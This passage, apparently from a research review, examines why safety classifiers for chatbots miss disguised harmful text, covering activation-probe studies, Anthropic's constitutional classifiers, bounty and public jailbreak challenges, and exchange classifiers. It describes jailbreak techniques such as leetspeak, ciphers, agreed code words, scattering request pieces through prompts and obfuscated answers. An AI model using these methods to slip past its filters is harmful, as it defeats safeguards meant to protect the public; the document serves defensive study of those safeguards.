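where *μ* is the average activation in that layer and *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers tune. The function tanh flattens out for large inputs, so ordinary values hardly change while extreme ones end up within *α* of the average. According to Gao and colleagues this stopped over 98% of jailbreaks on average and cost the model less than 2% of its performance on general tasks.

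This is the best support for the second claim, because moving the activations changed what the model did, but it has gaps. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations were inside the harmful region before the defence, but some of those jailbreaks still succeeded without crossing the boundary. A large random push may also damage the model's general processing, so a less successful defence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less sensitive to harm. Leetspeak was not one of the seven methods. The closest method draws words as pictures made of characters, while several others add text optimised by a program.

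Gao and colleagues also conclude that no straight line separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers. If so, linear probes would work poorly in those layers. I wouldn't put much weight on this conclusion, because it rests on a two-dimensional map of a space with thousands of dimensions. Two groups of points can overlap on such a map without overlapping in the full space, just as the shadows of two birds can cross when the birds are far apart.

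### Probes that met an unfamiliar jailbreak

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods, including leetspeak, to 300 harmful requests. Their dataset has 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the 300 unaltered requests, since 35 times 300 is 10,500. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the prompt's last token.

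When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left one method out of the training data and tested the probe on that method alone. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and for many methods the probe did worse than chance. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Kirch, Field and Casper found the same pattern in Gemma-7B, where a linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to an average of 64% on unfamiliar ones. Leetspeak succeeded in 16% of attempts on that model, above the median of 4%.

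All the requests in the dataset were harmful, so the probes could not learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They learned to predict which jailbreaks work. Their poor transfer suggests that different methods move activations out of the refusal region in different directions, so a defender who has studied one method may know little about the next. The results do not show that harm becomes undetectable when the style changes, and a probe for harm itself could still transfer better.

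### Registering harm and refusing

A model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this in Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B by comparing activations at two places in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's message. The second is the last of the few marker tokens that chat software adds after the message to show that the model's turn comes next.

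When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the message resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but at the last marker they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. So the activations seem to reflect mainly harm at the end of the message and mainly whether the model will refuse a few tokens later. When the researchers removed the markers, the refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 96% to 59% in Llama 3-8B, and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

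To check that this was more than a correlation, they devised a test in which registering harm and refusing should lead to opposite replies. They took a harmless question, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added an instruction to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally replied "No". Pushing its activations along the direction for harm changed the reply to "Certainly", while pushing them along the direction for refusal generally left it at "No". In Llama 2-7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

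To measure how often models register harm in requests that they answer, Zhao and colleagues compared the activations *a* at the end of the message with the average for known harmful requests, *m*₁, and the average for known harmless ones, *m*₂:

*s* = cos(*a*, *m*₁) − cos(*a*, *m*₂)

They averaged *s* over all the layers and counted a request as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the share of harmful requests that were harmful by this measure even though the model complied with them.

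| Type of request | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an optimised string of text at the end | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Reworded to be persuasive | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Inside a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| No jailbreak | 94% | 59% | 55% |

Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the measure classified between 78.5% and 100% as harmless, so it did not classify every request as harmful. In many successful jailbreaks, then, the signal of harm was present but the model did not refuse. Persuasive rewording more often removed the signal as well, at least in Llama 2-7B. None of these jailbreaks used odd spelling or a code.

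The finding also changes how to interpret earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues point out that many of them, including that of Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, took activations from the end of the prompt, where they mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. A jailbreak may resemble a harmless request there simply because the model is about to answer both. Gao and colleagues also used the last token, so their safety boundary may mostly separate prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers.

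### Evidence from other languages

Translation, like leetspeak, changes the tokens but keeps the meaning, and researchers have studied it more thoroughly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use much the same direction for refusal in every language it covered. But in many languages, harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated at the layer where refusal begins.

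Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, using 385 harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart for each. For most languages, a probe could tell the two kinds apart well. Its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. Even so, the models complied far more often in some of these languages than in English. The harm was detectable, but the activations did not go far enough in the direction of refusal to trigger one. In a few languages with very little training data the probe itself came close to guessing. (The compliance figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, which would include confused ones.)

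The study also found that, in the languages with the least training data, the directions that signalled harm were almost at right angles to the English ones. A model can therefore keep information about harm when a request changes form, but represent it in a different direction, which a probe trained only on English would miss. The near-neighbour hypothesis would not hold in such a case, even though the model had understood the request.

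### What carries over to current models

The second claim has direct support, because researchers have made refusals appear or disappear by changing activations. For leetspeak, the first claim has only indirect support, because none of these studies gave a model that reads leetspeak fluently the same harmful request in normal spelling and in leetspeak, then measured harm and refusal separately. Most of the models whose activations researchers could inspect were too small to read leetspeak well, and the jailbreaks they analysed most closely mostly used other methods.

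Applying these findings to filters is also an inference, because the experiments examined the chatbot itself. Applying them to disguised answers is another, because the main measurements come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They do not show whether a signal of harm persists through several hundred tokens of disguised text. The signal is more likely to be present at the start when the request is in plain English, because the model can easily interpret it.

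Larger models read altered spelling much better than Vicuna does, as the tests by Hou and colleagues showed, so the first claim is more plausible for them than for the models in these studies. But the second claim should be less true of them, because their developers have had more time to train them on disguised requests. Kirch and colleagues found that probes transferred better in a Mistral model without safety tuning than in the other four, so the layout of representation space may depend a good deal on how a developer trained the model. Style still matters in larger systems, however. A 2025 study of more than 20 models found that harmful requests written as poems succeeded more often than the same requests in prose.

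If a filter misses harmful text in leetspeak, its developer can test whether the filter's activations still contain a signal of harm. If they do, training the filter on harmful examples in leetspeak should teach it to use that signal. If they don't because the filter can't decode leetspeak, the same examples first have to teach it to do so, and a very small filter may not have the capacity to learn to decode more than a few disguises.

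## Early 2025: classifiers trained to read disguised text

To train a filter to recognize harmful text in unusual spellings, a developer needs many labeled examples of it. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to produce them. They had first trained the chatbot itself on successful jailbreaks, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for example from prose to computer code. So they switched to separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, which they could retrain when they noticed a gap, without changing the chatbot.

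### From written rules to training examples

The method starts with a list of rules in plain English, which the researchers call a constitution. One version, for chemical weapons, lists harmful activities such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up production. Its list of harmless topics is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, the colours of fireworks and making a sandwich. It also includes Ponzi schemes, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical weapons content.

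Four steps turn the rules into training data:

1. A model trained to follow instructions without refusing writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model finds and removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers expand the set by translating and paraphrasing examples, varying the instructions that precede a conversation, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining several of these.
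4. They add ordinary harmless text from outside contractors.

The third step, augmentation, is supposed to change an example's form but keep its meaning, so the label stays correct without anybody checking it again. For example, a service that banned baking advice could turn one forbidden sentence about bread into German, chatty and leetspeak versions, all labelled forbidden.

Harmless training examples need to be altered in the same way, or the classifier could learn to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm. The training data for Anthropic's first prototype included altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples. The researchers left some details out of the paper for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which disguises the classifiers were trained on.

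Adding examples generated from the harmless rules also improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though the comparison classifier already had a fixed pool of harmless text. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. A classifier that gives harmless text about baking powder too high a score needs a higher threshold to meet that limit, so it misses more jailbreaks.

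For the prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. These attacks and an equal number of harmless questions on the same topics made up less than 2% of the training data. Many of the invented attacks failed to get an answer to the original question, and training on these failed attacks made the classifiers worse.

### Refusing to agree on a code

The input classifier is a language model that receives a conversation inside a fixed template and completes a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful. Under the template's instructions, a conversation is harmful if it contains content about chemical weapons, or if the user tries to teach the chatbot a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the message is about. The classifier is also instructed to flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible.

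The second rule targets context-dependent disguises, which an output-only classifier cannot decode. The input classifier only has to detect that someone is setting up a code.

Under this rule, a teacher who wants a cipher puzzle for a class looks much like an attacker. The rule is also less effective against disguises the chatbot already knows, such as leetspeak. The user can ask for leetspeak in a word or two, and if the request gets through, the output classifier has to read the answer.

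### A score at every token

Chatbots normally show an answer as they write it, so Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. An extra layer called a value head converts the classifier's own activations into that prediction. (Probes on the chatbot's activations came into Anthropic's system later.)

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, or loss. For an answer of *T* tokens it is

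*L* = *λ*·*L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₜ is the predicted probability of harm after token *t*. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −ln *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The first term is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. It helps keep the classifier from overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight.

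Every token gets the label of the whole answer. "Put the" is labeled harmful if the sentence goes on to mention the bread and the oven, and harmless if it goes on to mention the cat and the garden. After two words, the classifier can at best estimate how often answers with that opening turn out to be harmful. It can become more confident as it reads more of the answer.

There are two natural choices for *p*ₜ. One is the current score, *s*ₜ. The other is the highest score so far, *m*ₜ, which matches how the system works in practice, because it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. But with the highest score, only one token in the answer so far affects how the classifier adjusts, and this can make training unstable. The researchers used a mixture:

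*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)·*s*ₜ + *ω*·*m*ₜ

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three-quarters done. Suppose the current score is 0.2 and the highest so far is 0.7. Three-eighths of the way through training, *ω* is 0.5, so the mixture is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The table gives the penalty at this token as *ω* changes.

| *ω* | *p*ₜ | Penalty if the answer is harmless | Penalty if the answer is harmful |
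|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Early in training, a brief jump to 0.7 in a harmless answer adds little to the loss once the score has come down again. By the end of training, it causes a loss of 1.20 at every later token whose score is no higher. The classifier therefore learns to avoid such jumps, which in use could cut off a harmless answer halfway. In a harmful answer, a high score instead keeps the loss low at later tokens, so the classifier no longer has to keep repeating it.

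In the researchers' comparison, the kind of classifier used for prompts, which completed a sentence, was also more accurate on answers than the value head, but the value head was simpler to run token by token.

A classifier can also correctly flag a harmful answer but stop it too late. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, 96.7% of which the system blocked. They took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all 10,000 attempts.

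### Two months of attacks on the prototype

Anthropic ran a bounty programme for the prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises such contests. It chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. It told them how the system worked and, for most of the programme, which of their answers qualified, so that they could try again.

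Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with the hours participants reported, so it may be too high. Participants used encodings, role-play, text hidden in images and conversations that escalated gradually. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. One report seemed to meet this standard, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

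The prototype refused about 44% of what people asked it, too much for a commercial chatbot, so this was a test of whether such a defence was possible at all.

The result also depends on counting only complete success. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote on his blog the day Anthropic announced the work that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Participants found some jailbreaks of this kind. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the detail, which would meet a definition of "universal" that requires answers to only most of the questions. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

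Sharma and colleagues think the half-detail scores overstate the danger, because the most successful attackers exploited the grading more than the classifiers. They mainly reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that earned points through their length.

They also argue that complete success matters. In their illustration, a project has 50 steps, all of which must work. A step works 95% of the time if the attacker has full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the attacker gets full detail for 30 steps and half for the other 20, the chance of finishing is about 380,000 times smaller, or (0.95/0.5)²⁰, than with full detail throughout. Partial answers look nearly worthless here, but mostly because the researchers treat the steps as independent and give the attacker one try at each. As they acknowledge, a real person whose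 step fails can go back and ask what went wrong.

### A version people could use

For the improved system, Sharma and colleagues narrowed the subject to chemical weapons, expanded the harmless rules, and added training data and transformations. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had used before. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the work (2025) that, of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the chatbot alone and 4.4% against the chatbot with its classifiers.

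The rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude.ai, measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, but the classifiers blocked a larger share of harmless chemistry conversations. In those from WildChat, they blocked another 3.4% beyond the 3.6% that the chatbot already refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of chemical knowledge was probably one cause.

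The classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%. Nearly all of the increase must have come from the input classifier, because prompts in the researchers' sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. Checking answers took little compute by comparison, at least with a classifier that didn't also have to read the prompt.

### How the graders read disguised answers

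The success rates are accurate only if the grader can read the answers. Sharma and colleagues first had unguarded models answer each forbidden question and listed the key points the answers shared. A language model then looked for these points in each jailbroken answer. An attacker can easily decode an answer in base64, but a grader looking for English phrases might find none and record a failed jailbreak. Such errors would make the defence appear most effective against the disguises it had the most trouble reading.

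They therefore added a decoding stage. One model reads only the prompt, judges whether the answer will probably be disguised, and writes instructions for decoding it, including any list of substitutions the user specified. A second model receives the instructions and the answer, but not the prompt, and turns the answer into plain English. It must not correct mistakes or add anything, because then an answer garbled by the disguise would get credit for information the attacker never received.

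This would turn the code-word sentence about the letter and the drawer back into one about the bread and the oven. The graders could therefore use information that the output classifier never had. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had to judge the answer while it was still being generated.

### Practice on some disguises, performance on others

Augmentation, which adds transformed versions of text to the training data, is the obvious remedy for a filter that has never seen leetspeak, though it may not help with disguises missing from that data. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations, using a quarter of the usual training data, and compared how many jailbreaks each caught at the same false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more jailbreaks.

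The researchers also built a set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and transformations that were not in the training data. The output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar ones, but this may not mean that the training transfers to new disguises. The researchers give two other possible explanations. The unfamiliar part was the prompt, so the answers may still have resembled those in the training data. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also seemed more likely to damage the chatbot's answers, and garbled answers look suspicious. If either explanation is right, the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle a fluent answer in a new disguise.

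A later and much smaller classifier shows how narrow the benefit of this training can be. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* a 0.6-billion-parameter filter for Russian and English that their company built and tested. They trained it on harmful and harmless text in eight disguises, one of which imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to the wrong language. In an early build, the training and test versions of this disguise differed in only a few letters, and the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests. After they made the two versions match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Because they changed more than one thing, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from matching the letters. It does suggest that the filter had learned one specific set of letter substitutions better than it had learned to read substitutions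 in general.

The finished filter, however, wrongly flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in that disguise, compared with 1.6% in ordinary Russian. Oblakov and colleagues went through six rounds of adding data and changed the training objective once, but the shares of disguised harmful text caught and disguised harmless text blocked repeatedly rose or fell together. They kept the model the same size, so they can't say whether better data or a bigger model would let the filter catch more harmful text without blocking more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues' experiments partly support using a bigger model. Their larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

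Other developers have adopted augmentation. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a filter trained on text with typing errors, paraphrases and leetspeak substitutions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes what it calls the first openly available filter built on Anthropic's method. Its training data includes both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages, so that the filter doesn't treat an unfamiliar language as a warning sign in itself. The filter checks only prompts, so it can't catch a disguised answer.

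A program can also restore normal spelling before the filter reads the text. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for Polish, tests such a program on leetspeak and look-alike letters. On a scale where a perfect filter scores 1, the filter scored 0.496 on the original prompts, 0.415 on the same prompts in leetspeak, and 0.471 after the program cleaned them up. The program therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss without retraining the filter. *Baszta* acknowledges that the test was partly circular, because the program reversed substitutions that the researchers had made themselves. This method would also work on answers, but not on code words, which are already spelled correctly.

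### The public demonstration

Anthropic announced the classifiers on 3 February 2025 and invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by them. The challenge ran for a week and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

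No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline universal because the participant who found it had to supply parts of the final answer. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

This does not contradict the paper's finding of no universal jailbreak, because the two tests involved different people, questions and rules.

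| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry | An automatic grader |
| People who answered every question | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

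The classifiers probably differed too. The bounty programme used the very cautious prototype. The demonstration covered the same subject as the improved system and presumably used something close to it, which would have been less cautious and so easier to break. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, but this seems to refer to the demonstration.

Passing the first level was common. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it, the same as the number of participants, so the participant count presumably excludes everyone who failed there. But the first question was a mild one about protective precautions, and when Willison put it to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he got a confident answer with a disclaimer.

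The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made a few mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. In most of these cases, participants ran it again.

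Anthropic listed ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier among the most successful strategies, along with replacing telltale words with harmless ones, role-play, and slipping instructions into the prompt. So both self-contained and context-dependent disguises worked at least some of the time, even though Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. Anthropic did not report how often each strategy succeeded or whether the classifiers had been trained on the same ciphers, so it is unclear whether more augmentation would have stopped these disguises. It probably would not have been enough to stop the code words. When Cunningham and colleagues tested this generation of classifiers further, they found that disguised answers were one of its two main weaknesses.

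## 2025: disguised answers that passed the output classifier

Cunningham and colleagues described both weaknesses in a January 2026 paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR later accepted. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a long, otherwise ordinary prompt, and has the model reassemble them. The input classifier then doesn't detect the request. In output obfuscation attacks, testers got models to disguise their answers, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings" or giving instructions in metaphors and riddles.

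The attacks work well in combination. A user who had hidden a request from the input classifier could have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues had relied on the input classifier to block anyone who tried to set up a code, but a user could scatter the instructions for the code through the prompt as well. Neither classifier had enough of the conversation to detect the attack.

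Government testers had found similar problems earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute on several versions of the classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions by using ciphers, by using character substitutions (the category that includes leetspeak), and by splitting harmful strings into pieces. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded whole conversations. Anthropic responded to that jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching only that vulnerability. The new structure was probably the exchange classifier, though Anthropic does not say so.

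Anthropic gave these testers unprotected versions of its models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. That is far more help than an ordinary attacker would have, so their success is poor evidence of how quickly an outsider would find the same weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that the resulting improvements let its systems block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", a claim that no finite number of tests could establish.

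### Three reasons for a miss

A filter can let a disguised answer through for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why the filter misses the answer | Harmless example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the form | Leetspeak, with a filter trained only on normal spelling | Training examples in leetspeak |
| It is weaker than the model it guards | Leetspeak or base64, with a filter too small to decode it | A larger filter, or a program that decodes the text first |
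| The meaning is not in the answer | "Letter" for bread, by agreement with the user | The prompt |

Leetspeak can cause a miss for either of the reasons in the first two rows, depending on the filter. Only disguises that depend on context, such as code words, belong in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues note that a reader can understand many disguised answers, such as those in base64, without the input. A better output-only classifier could in principle catch those.

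A filter may label a leetspeak prompt "safe" because it has never learned leetspeak or because it cannot decode it. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such cases apart by examining the filter's activations. They gave two open filters, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it without retraining to the encoded versions. If the probe still detects harm in a prompt that the filter passes, the filter has the information and may only need more training.

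A standard significance test accepted the probe's readings for 17 of the 19 encodings with Llama Guard and 12 with WildGuard. After the researchers controlled for sources of error, three and four remained, respectively. For one Caesar cipher, the probe had seemed to detect harm in 77% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none of them. But the language model underneath Llama Guard could not decode that cipher, so the researchers concluded that the probe was picking up surface features. Length was another source of error, since the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and an encoding usually preserves the difference. The probe could also recognise particular prompts that it had already seen in plain text.

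One of the surviving encodings replaces ordinary letters with look-alike characters, which makes it the closest of the 19 to leetspeak. Llama Guard blocked 92 of the 100 harmful prompts in this form, and WildGuard blocked 75. Another encoding puts invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of these prompts and WildGuard blocked 71. The probe detected harm in about 8 of the prompts that Llama Guard missed and about 7 of those that WildGuard missed. More training could probably fix those misses, although the researchers did not test whether the filters can use the information the probe found.

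On genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 prompts in 100. The filters probably lacked the ability to read them, because one of the underlying language models could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings and the other could not decode 14. Zhang and colleagues, however, call these cases unmeasured, since a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way. Size does not fully explain the results either, because on one encoding Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none, though they have almost the same number of parameters. All these results are for disguised prompts, and the filters might do better or worse on disguised answers.

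### A model stronger than its filter

The earlier classifiers were protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 when Anthropic's testers attacked them. The input classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and the output classifier was smaller still. The weakest of the three models therefore had to classify the disguised answers without access to the prompt.

An attacker needs a disguise that the model can write but the filter cannot read, and more of these exist when the model is much more capable than the filter. A filter built on one of the small models that failed Hou and colleagues' leetspeak test might still recognize enough words to flag an answer, but it would struggle to judge a technical one. Attackers cannot keep choosing harder disguises indefinitely, because the model also makes more mistakes in them. Two attacks of this kind considerably reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on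 difficult science questions.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters with less computing time than the model they protect required a specially designed model, but *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can already exploit this difference in unmodified commercial systems.

A developer can reduce the difference by using a larger filter or running a decoder before the filter. Either should help with leetspeak and base64, but neither would help with agreed code words, however large the filter.

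### The same sentence in two conversations

Two users of the service that bans baking advice could receive the same answer, "Put the letter in the drawer at sunset." One has set up the code in which "letter" means bread and asked when to start baking. The other is planning a treasure hunt and asked for an instruction to give a helper.

An output-only classifier calculates its score from the answer:

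*s* = *f*(answer)

The two answers are identical, so any function *f* gives them the same score, and the classifier has to block both or allow both. More training can only improve its estimate of how often people use this sentence as a code.

Some invented numbers show what blocking it would cost. Suppose the service gives 10 million answers a day. In 10 of them the sentence is baking advice, and in 1,000 it really is about a letter. The chance that any one of them is baking advice is then

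*P*(code | sentence) = 10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If the classifier blocks the sentence, it stops all 10 forbidden answers but also 1,000 innocent ones, so 99% of the blocks are false alarms. The refusal rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.073% of real traffic, which would be 7,300 of the 10 million answers, so blocking this one sentence would increase refusals by about a seventh, and blocking seven such sentences would nearly double them. The baker could get around the block the next day by switching to "parcel" and "cupboard".

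A classifier that also receives the prompt can score the two conversations differently. If it caught 9 of the 10 coded answers and wrongly blocked 1% of the innocent ones, it would block 19 answers in all, 9 of them correctly.

Real answers are usually longer than one sentence, and quantities or temperatures can reveal the subject. The chance that a page of text is in code may therefore be much higher than 1%, even when the classifier can't see the prompt. The argument is strictly true only when the disguised answer is exactly what an innocent user might receive.

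A related experiment in *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *Unread or Unenforced?*, changed what each filter could read while keeping the filter itself the same. The researchers put harmful requests into images, which four of their five filters could not process. When they transcribed the images into text, the share of requests that these four filters blocked rose by between 69 and 84 percentage points. It rose by only 17 points for the fifth filter, which could already read images.

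False alarms depended heavily on the filter. With the transcripts, Llama Guard 3 blocked another 9% of harmless requests, and WildGuard blocked another 69%. The extra information did little for security overall, because an attacker could choose among eleven disguises, some of which did not use images. With the best filter alone, at least one disguise worked for 66% of the harmful requests on the study's main model. When the researchers added a step that transcribed and decoded each prompt, the best result was 68%.

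### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

This would take a lot of computation if the classifier had to reread the conversation for every batch. For a prompt and answer of average length in Sharma and colleagues' sample, and batches of, for example, 50 tokens, it would process about 255,000 tokens. Instead, the classifier stores its computations for the text it has already read, a technique called prompt caching, and processes about 19,900 tokens plus any it needs to produce the scores.

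For the code-word answer, the classifier needs to connect "letter" in the answer with the earlier agreement that it means bread. Cunningham and colleagues expected the exchange classifier to help against reconstruction attacks too, because the model often assembles the scattered pieces in its answer. The result tends to look like the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block, so the attack may become visible only after the model starts writing.

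Anthropic used its existing input classifier, without extra training, and let it keep reading into the answer. That would not work with every filter. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared the same classifiers with and without the model's response, and the response helped only those built to read it. Anthropic's input classifier is a general language model that already reads conversations inside a template, which may be why it could also handle answers.

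### The red-teaming comparison

Anthropic tested both systems by red-teaming, or inviting people to break them. Participants had to find a jailbreak that worked on eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions to the half-detail standard of the earlier bounty programme.

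| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| What read the answers | A small internal model, without the prompt | Claude Haiku 3.5, with the prompt |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Exact 95% Poisson interval (own arithmetic) | 10.0 to 32.0 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
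| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find one of these | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Relative compute cost | 100% | 150% |
| Refusal rate on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the older pair, without blocking more traffic overall. The researchers had set both systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat, and in the first week of real use the exchange classifier refused about half as much traffic as the older pair. Anthropic said the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half.

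The counts are too small to be confident of that. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and an exact interval contains every average that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. The upper limit for a count of 2 is the average *μ* at which 2 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−*μ*)·(1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2) = 0.025

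The solution is *μ* = 7.2, and dividing by 226,000 queries gives 32 vulnerabilities per million queries. The upper limit for the older system, 22.2 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, is almost exactly the same rate. The older system's whole interval lies inside the exchange classifier's.

A direct comparison, also calculated for this report, supports the same conclusion. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all queries. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, it would have had an average of 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The older system had 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities per query (Cunningham and colleagues say 2.2), but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19. The data are compatible with either a huge improvement or an exchange classifier that was twice as easy to break.

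These intervals are probably too narrow. One participant can send thousands of queries and submit several versions of the same idea, so the vulnerabilities may not be independent. The query counts also include only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers. The researchers used this rule to exclude people using the free access for other purposes, but it makes each system's query count depend partly on how often that system refused requests.

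A later two-stage version, also made of exchange classifiers, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Pooling the results from both versions lowers the chance of so few vulnerabilities without any real improvement to about 8%. That is better evidence, although Anthropic had changed half of the questions and the prizes by then.

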